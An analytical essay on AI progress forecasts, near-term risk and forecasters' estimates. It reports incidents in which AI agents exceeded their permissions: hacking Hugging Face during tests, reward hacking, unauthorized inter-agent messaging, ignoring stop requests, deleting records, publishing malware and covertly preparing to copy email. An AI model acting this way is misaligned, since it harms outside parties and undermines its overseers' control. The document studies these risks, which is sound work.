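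For the central measurement, METR compared growth in AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, before and after October 2025, including models that Anthropic had not released. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

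This is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but it has several weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that AECI may overstate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which doesn't advance the frontier.

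The result also depends on when the faster period is taken to begin. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's earlier figures for growth up to Mythos Preview, which rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the faster period begins at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it begins one model later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits quite well. A jump might come from one unusually large model, which would be weaker evidence about next year than a lasting change of slope.

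Staff estimates don't help much. In informal polls, employees with the newest internal model said they worked about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. If every researcher really were 12 times as fast and progress only doubled, most of the speedup was not producing progress.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic used its right to remove it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement,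 and METR's own researchers disagreed about some of it.

### Did a forecast move by five months?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that, with AI's help, progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, roughly the figure if AI accounts for 80 percent of METR's speed-up. This estimate put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) misreported this as the group pulling its timeline forward by five months.

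Their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" moved by much more than five months. A company reaches that point, roughly, when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave an even chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development, so Kokotajlo's estimate moved earlier by about a year or more. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

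The group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data, so their rough agreement could reflect a shared error. The earliest date came from keeping only those runs of the group's model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Before the METR report, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent. That poor forecast for this year is a reason to have less confidence in the model's date for next year.

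Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Better models supply more research labour, but experiments also need computers, and a shortage of them could slow progress.

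The pace of progress depends heavily on this feedback. Suppose the first step in capability takes a year, and each later step takes 80 percent as long as the one before. Ten steps then take about four and a half years. If each step instead takes 25 percent longer than the last, because the easy discoveries come first, ten steps take about 33 years. After one or two steps, observers could hardly tell these cases apart.

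### Shorter tasks in real offices

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued in November that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. Agents succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

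METR had warned of such a gap. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge that nobody has written down. The AI agents it tested also did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's growth rate real work would lag the benchmark by 21 months. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A widening gap would push the dates back by much more, but four months is a short period for judging a growth rate.

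*ИИ-агенты OpenAI* also gives OpenAI's results for longer tasks, which look better. Between March and the autumn, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of 4 to 8 hours. By the autumn, the agents were therefore doing better on 4-to-8-hour tasks than they had on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the length of task they could handle doubled at least once in seven or eight months. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents.

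Both pictures can be right, because success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the agents often fail at short tasks but still complete many long ones. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two autumn figures gives a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

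*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a new benchmark of valuable work in fields such as chip design, law and biology. The best model scores only 12 percent, which shows that AI still fails at a great deal of expert work. The score is weak evidence of how long that will last, since benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks that current models can't do.

### How earlier forecasts did

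Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50 percent.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On the four AI questions whose answers were known by then, the experts had on average given the actual outcome a probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent. Skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't carry over to AI,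 though four related questions are a small sample.

Forecasts about whole jobs have tended to err in the opposite direction, by expecting machines to take over too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them. This fits Naam's evidence fairly well, since a machine can pass the tests in a field long before it can take over the work.

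When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, many still expected it to take decades for machines to outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047, down from 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job. These forecasts can't be very precise if they shift by 13 years in one year and by decades with the wording. They also predate most of the progress described here, but newer forecasts of 2027 depend heavily on a single year's data from one company.

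### Extending the line

The table extends the trend to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). The METR rows assume a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours in April 2026. The OpenAI rows start from Naam's 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026.

| Starting point | Doubling time | A month's work | A year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests | 104 days | March 2027 | April 2028 |
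| METR's tests | 129 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| METR's tests | 158 days | September 2027 | April 2029 |
| METR's tests | 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| Work at OpenAI | 129 days | January 2030 | May 2031 |
| Work at OpenAI | 1 year | Early 2036 | 2039 |

If the doubling time stays at 129 days, switching from the tests to real work and requiring a higher success rate delays the dates by less than three years. With a doubling time of one year, the dates move into the second half of the 2030s. So the growth rate on real work is the most important thing to measure, and it has the shortest record.

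We can extend a trend for a while if its causes are still operating. METR's time horizons have grown steadily through several generations of models, so predicting another doubling or two on similar tasks is much safer than predicting seven. Beyond that, we need a reason to think the causes will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing. Developers can quickly raise that share while it is small, but it can't exceed 100 percent. Anthropic's scores up to October don't show this slowdown yet.

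Electricity and chips are another limit. If a developer's largest data centre draws 1 gigawatt and its needs triple every year, it would need 243 gigawatts after five years, about half of what the United States uses on average. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of computing, data or ideas that would block progress at Anthropic within twelve months, although it changed its mind several times and was not confident. Even if it was right, progress could run into such a limit in 2029.

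A trend in task length also doesn't show what length is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what task length, or horizon, an AI would need to handle to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would do. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

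When people call present AI safe in the near term, they usually mean the next few years, and they assume that systems will remain like today's. If Lifland and his colleagues are right, that assumption could fail in 2027, and people may learn little about the models of 2028 by studying those of 2026. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2047 has more reason to treat the long run as a separate question. But the researchers in Grace's survey, who gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2047, also gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027.

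## Is the danger from present systems still small?

Andrew Ng gave the best-known assurance about the near term in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, which could become a problem one day, but only after people get there.

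Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. When an interviewer asked about the next forty years, he replied that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His example was translation programs, which had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet translated worse than people who had read a fraction as much.

His comparison combines two claims: that AI won't cause a catastrophe soon, and that researchers have nothing useful to study yet. Either can be true without the other. Astronomers, for example, can usefully study an asteroid that won't come near the earth for a century. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), supporters of early research had already accepted the first claim and rejected the second. They didn't think human-level machines were likely within twenty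 years, but they expected that making such machines safe would take several decades.

### The assurances of 2016

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by seventeen experts for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project based at Stanford University, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The experts wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to in the near future. They also warned that fear could hinder work on making AI safe by slowing AI down or driving it underground, so, unlike Ng, they thought there was safety work to do.

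One of the seventeen was Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI. In March 2016 he had asked 193 fellows of the main American scientific society for AI one question: when would people achieve superintelligence? AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

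In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni's survey hadn't asked about a threat. They said he treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and therefore as no threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", although he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. They preferred Nick Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni stood by the need for data and wrote that "time will tell".

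The claim that no catastrophe was near has held up for ten years. No AI system has come close to destroying humanity, and the fellows were right that superintelligence wouldn't arrive by March 2026. The Stanford panel's forecast runs to 2030, so it could still prove wrong. Ng's estimate of hundreds of years looks much less likely to hold, given the dates in Katja Grace's survey.

Ng's claim that there was nothing to study was already doubtful when he made it. Around 2016, researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to hit the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the example in its account of a real break-in, which the company blames partly on the same kind of behaviour. So anyone who studied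 the boat in 2016 was working on a relevant problem. Ng could fairly answer that ten years of such work did not prevent the break-in.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It meant to keep the agents running on these models off the internet, but they got onto it. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

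According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 communicated with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face's security team then spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, according to the California lawsuit described in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

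The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. The company says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the company began stopping the tests on 19 July. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

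OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident. Agents cheated for higher rewards, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking another company because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had got it. The system didn't check this, so continuing the attack did not raise their scores.

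Outsiders had limited time to check this account. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But according to The Decoder, METR, which ran the investigation, thinks a thorough one would have to go much further, with investigators running the models themselves, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Three people could hardly do all that in six days, so the explanation of why the models behaved this way is still largely OpenAI's.

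Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during security tests. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* describes what followed.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read a user's personal information |
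| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then backed off |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which real systems installed |

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

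The number of such cases is unclear. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the state's attorney general referred to at least 80 cyber incidents, some involving government databases that hold health information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has found the same problem. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but some of these may turn out to be trivial.

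The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August. That is only 8 percent above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, although AI capability grew quickly in between. However, the count depends on what people notice and report, and the break-in at Hugging Face counts the same as a minor lapse.

Some people have blamed AI for things it apparently didn't do. In November, computer failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. The secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, though Mullin was 98 percent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigators traced the aviation problem to the installation of a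 router, JPMorgan Chase found a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. The July break-in, which was real, made a false alarm easier to believe.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The incidents are poor evidence of the worst that present systems could do, because nobody was trying to cause a disaster. Safety researchers therefore also test what models can do in areas where misuse could kill many people.

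The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In August it reported 19 cases in which models took unauthorized actions, some of which involved deceiving people. Seventeen of the cases involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one case in which an agent invented identities to plant malicious software.

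On 28 September AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its task without being asked, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have been more willing to attack, or it may only have been better at completing the attacks that both models started. These problems need different remedies, because better training might make a model less willing to attack but would leave its ability available to anyone who removed the filters.

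Developers also set their own danger thresholds, which are levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the top level, "Critical". The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework said the thresholds concerned severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By OpenAI's assessment, a present system without safeguards could therefore be dangerous on a very large scale. But a disaster of that size would fall far short of crippling humanity, so someone can accept this assessment and still think the existential risk from present systems is small.

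The findings are less clear in biology. In June Anthropic said Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Such judgements rely heavily on written tests and expert opinion. Someone who gets good answers about laboratory work may still fail to carry it out, because much of it depends on practical skill.

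One randomized trial tested this directly by having 153 novices do a series of biology tasks in a laboratory, some with help from AI models of mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The main measure was completing the core tasks, which 5.2 percent of the AI group did, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. So the models gave novices no measurable advantage, although models had done well on written biology questions.

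With groups of about equal size, those percentages mean about four successes in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the true effect of AI could be anywhere from a drop of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. It is also weak evidence about people who already have training and equipment, the group Anthropic worries about. Models have improved considerably since the trial, and as of October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a similar one with newer models.

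More than a hundred experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. They also judged that the systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own for long periods.

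Russell uses "loss of control" more broadly. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he told a conference in November. A United Nations panel of scientists also defines it broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July incident meets that definition because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents. It doesn't meet the narrower one in the International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI could shut the agents down once it noticed them. The experts' February judgement therefore still held after the summer, although the improvement they mentioned was easier to see by then.

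### Did careless testing cause the incidents?

Many of the facts fit the view that people tested powerful tools carelessly and escaped with limited damage. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into things, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public models, and had set many of them tasks that may have been impossible. It then overlooked the warnings. Some developers had told models they were in a simulation when the models were connected to the internet. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an analyst at the security company Forescout argues that security professionals were familiar with the problem, which was that the technology enforced a different boundary from the one in the instructions.

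The agents don't seem to have been malicious either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it found out what it could do. If carelessness was the only cause, better isolation and monitoring should largely solve the problem, much as Pinker and Korman would expect.

Carelessness during the test doesn't explain what had happened earlier, in training. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in a training run where OpenAI hadn't given them a way to communicate. As training went on, they left messages and probed the limits of their environment more often. In some cases the training process rewarded agents that had succeeded by prohibited means. A more secure test in July would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have had a model inclined to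 look for a way out.

It also doesn't explain why agents went ahead after recognizing the problem. One noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI also describes an agent that paused over whether to run unauthorized code there, until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Badly set limits can explain why an agent oversteps by accident, but these agents had some idea of where the limits were supposed to be.

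Carelessness is also a less reassuring explanation when several leading developers are careless. A design that is safe only when people handle it carefully isn't very safe if the companies with the most capable systems are rushing. An estimate of the danger has to include the mistakes people actually make.

### Was it the failure that people had predicted?

People who expect the danger to grow can point out that Norbert Wiener was already warning in 1960 about machines that take orders too literally and act too fast for their operators to control. OpenAI's agents attacked another company to pass an exam, and OpenAI took more than a week to link them to the attack. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might help the group later, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

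On this view, people escaped serious harm because the agents weren't yet capable enough to cause it. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Dario Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of the same kind could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he gave a time frame, people can start checking his forecast in March 2027.

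But the agents had orders to hack. Attacking the wrong computer during a hacking test is a smaller step than attacking one while booking a flight. The case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is more worrying in this respect. An agent that had lost its earlier context wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was an unintended effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure.

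The agents also differed from the machine that people fear most, one that hides its intentions until it is strong enough to win. They left a record of much of what they were doing, in reasoning and messages that investigators could later read. They also got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. Some of this clumsiness may disappear as models improve. Better models may or may not leave such a readable record, which matters because investigators learned most of what they know about the incident from it.

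The growing number of disclosures is weaker evidence of growing danger than it may seem. After July, companies searched their old records with better tools and under pressure from regulators, so they would have found more cases even if incidents had not become more frequent.

Both views can be partly right, because they concern different parts of the formula *h* = *d* × *f*. The incidents show that safeguards inside leading companies could fail for weeks, so *f*, the share of catastrophes that safeguards miss, was probably high during these tests. The limited damage, the biology trial and the judgement of the International AI Safety Report suggest that *d*, the danger without safeguards, is still low for existential harm. If so, present systems are fairly safe mainly because of what they can't do. This protection is weaker than good safeguards would provide, because developers are working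 to make the systems more capable.

Further incidents should help to show how much of the problem was carelessness. If carelessness was the main cause, break-ins should become rare as companies isolate their tests properly, even while models improve. If the models' training is mainly responsible, similar behaviour should keep appearing in new forms. The email case happened after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, but it is only one case and did no harm.

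Better evidence may come from the four outside organizations that OpenAI has since agreed to let into its laboratories. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

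## What risk do forecasters assign to different time spans?

Tests of present systems can't show how likely a catastrophe is by 2050 or 2100, so researchers have asked people for probabilities at several dates. The answers are educated guesses at best, but they can show whether disagreements about AI concern the next few years, the rest of the century, or something other than time.

### The tournament of 2022

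From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 forecasters were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another, and competed for prizes. The organizers could not award prizes after an extinction, so for distant dates they rewarded forecasters for predicting what other forecasters would answer.

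*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. It also reports that opinions barely converged, although the tournament's organizers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce agreement (Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament*).

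The forecasters also considered a smaller catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Each yearly figure below is an average for the years since the previous date. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another.

| Date | Superforecasters: total risk by then | Risk per year | AI experts: total risk by then | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
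| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0012% | 0.35% | 0.04% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.036% | 5% | 0.23% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 0.028% | 12% | 0.14% |

Both groups thought the years to 2030 fairly safe and the following decades much less so. After 2030, the yearly risk rises about thirtyfold in the superforecasters' estimates and about fivefold in the experts'. So even the superforecasters, who were less worried, expected the danger to grow. The groups disagreed about how high the risk would get, but both expected it to dip after 2050.

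The superforecasters put the risk of extinction low partly because they expected advanced AI to arrive late. When they assumed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, would exist by 2070, their estimate of the risk more than quadrupled. But the experts' estimate would presumably rise under that assumption too, so different expected dates can't explain the whole gap between the two groups.

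### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander suspected that many people in the tournament had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb them. The institute tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

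The organizers chose 22 people for their opposing opinions. The eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The organizers expected each of the eleven "concerned" participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested many of them.

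The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarize each other's views. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

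| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| Before 2100, AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
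| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The argument changed hardly anyone's mind. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 came out, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's case well. Alexander's suspicion therefore looks mostly wrong, at least for these people. The size of the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general, because the organizers had picked people with very different views.

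The participants and organizers also proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change somebody's mind about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

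That is a very small step. One reason is that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would worry them more. The concerned group would relax somewhat if AI kept improving for years and nobody found dangerous abilities. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, but it isn't a clear case because OpenAI could still stop its agents once it noticed them.

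### The next thousand years

Over the next thousand years the two groups almost agree, at 30 and 40 percent, but Rosenberg and colleagues used a much broader outcome for this question. It included extinction, a loss of half the population because an AI system had the wrong goals, and a world in which people survive but rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The similar estimates therefore don't show that the groups expect the same disaster on different dates.

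Even with a constant hazard rate, a longer period means a higher total. A probability *p* for the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would become

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1000/77)

over a thousand years. The sceptics' 0.12 percent would grow to only 1.5 percent. Starting instead from their 1 percent for the death of most of humanity gives 12 percent. To reach 30, they must either have expected the yearly risk to rise after 2100 or have put a lot of weight on the milder outcomes, such as widespread misery.

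For the concerned group, the same formula turns 20 percent into 94 percent, far above the 40 percent they gave. So they must have expected the danger to fall sharply after this century, perhaps because people who had got through the arrival of very capable AI would know how to control it. If half of their 40 percent belongs to the years before 2100, a humanity that reaches 2100 unharmed has a 25 percent chance of severe harm in the remaining centuries. The same calculation gives about 29 percent for the sceptics. These calculations combine medians from different questions, but they suggest that the sceptics were at least as worried about the distant future as the concerned group was.

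This supports the view that the groups differ on timing, with the large qualification that nearly everyone expected AI to surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Some sceptics thought a machine would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that only humans would be able to do some tasks for a long time. They tended to think it would remain hard to kill everyone, and they had more faith in society's response. If they are right, the danger comes later and may also be smaller.

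*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the arguments that AI optimists and pessimists have made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The two sides differed much more in their forecasts and their ideas about intelligence and control than in their moral values.

The agreement about the next thousand years may also come partly from ignorance. Somebody with no idea what the year 2900 will be like has little reason to answer 1 percent or 99 percent, so two such people could easily give answers within ten points of each other. The disagreement about the next 77 years is probably better evidence of what the participants believed.

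### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which also supplied the forecasts of human-level AI by 2047, surveys far more people but in much less depth. Its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026. The answers date from December 2024, so they are a poor guide to what researchers thought after the incidents of 2026.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent the survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading conferences or journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked them to estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3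 percent.

A year earlier, 1,321 researchers had given a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent on the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median then doubled while the mean hardly changed. This can happen because people prefer round numbers, so many more answer 5 or 10 percent than 7 or 8. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more. In the 2023 edition, between 41 and 51 percent did, depending on the version, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. When opinion is split so evenly, the median can double if a few people move from 5 to 10 percent.

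In 2023 AI Impacts also tested whether the time span matters. One version of the question covered the next hundred years and another had no time limit, and the median answer was 5 percent for both. (IFLScience calls these figures means.) Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to fall within a century, as the concerned group in the institute's project seems to have done. Or they may have ignored the dates. People asked a quick question about a vague danger often give a number that reflects how worrying it sounds, which a hundred-year limit doesn't change much.

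Another comparison makes this second explanation more plausible. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that the median answer was 10 percent for the version of the question about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5 percent for the other versions. Losing control is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so the narrower question should have had the lower median. Different people may have answered the two versions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

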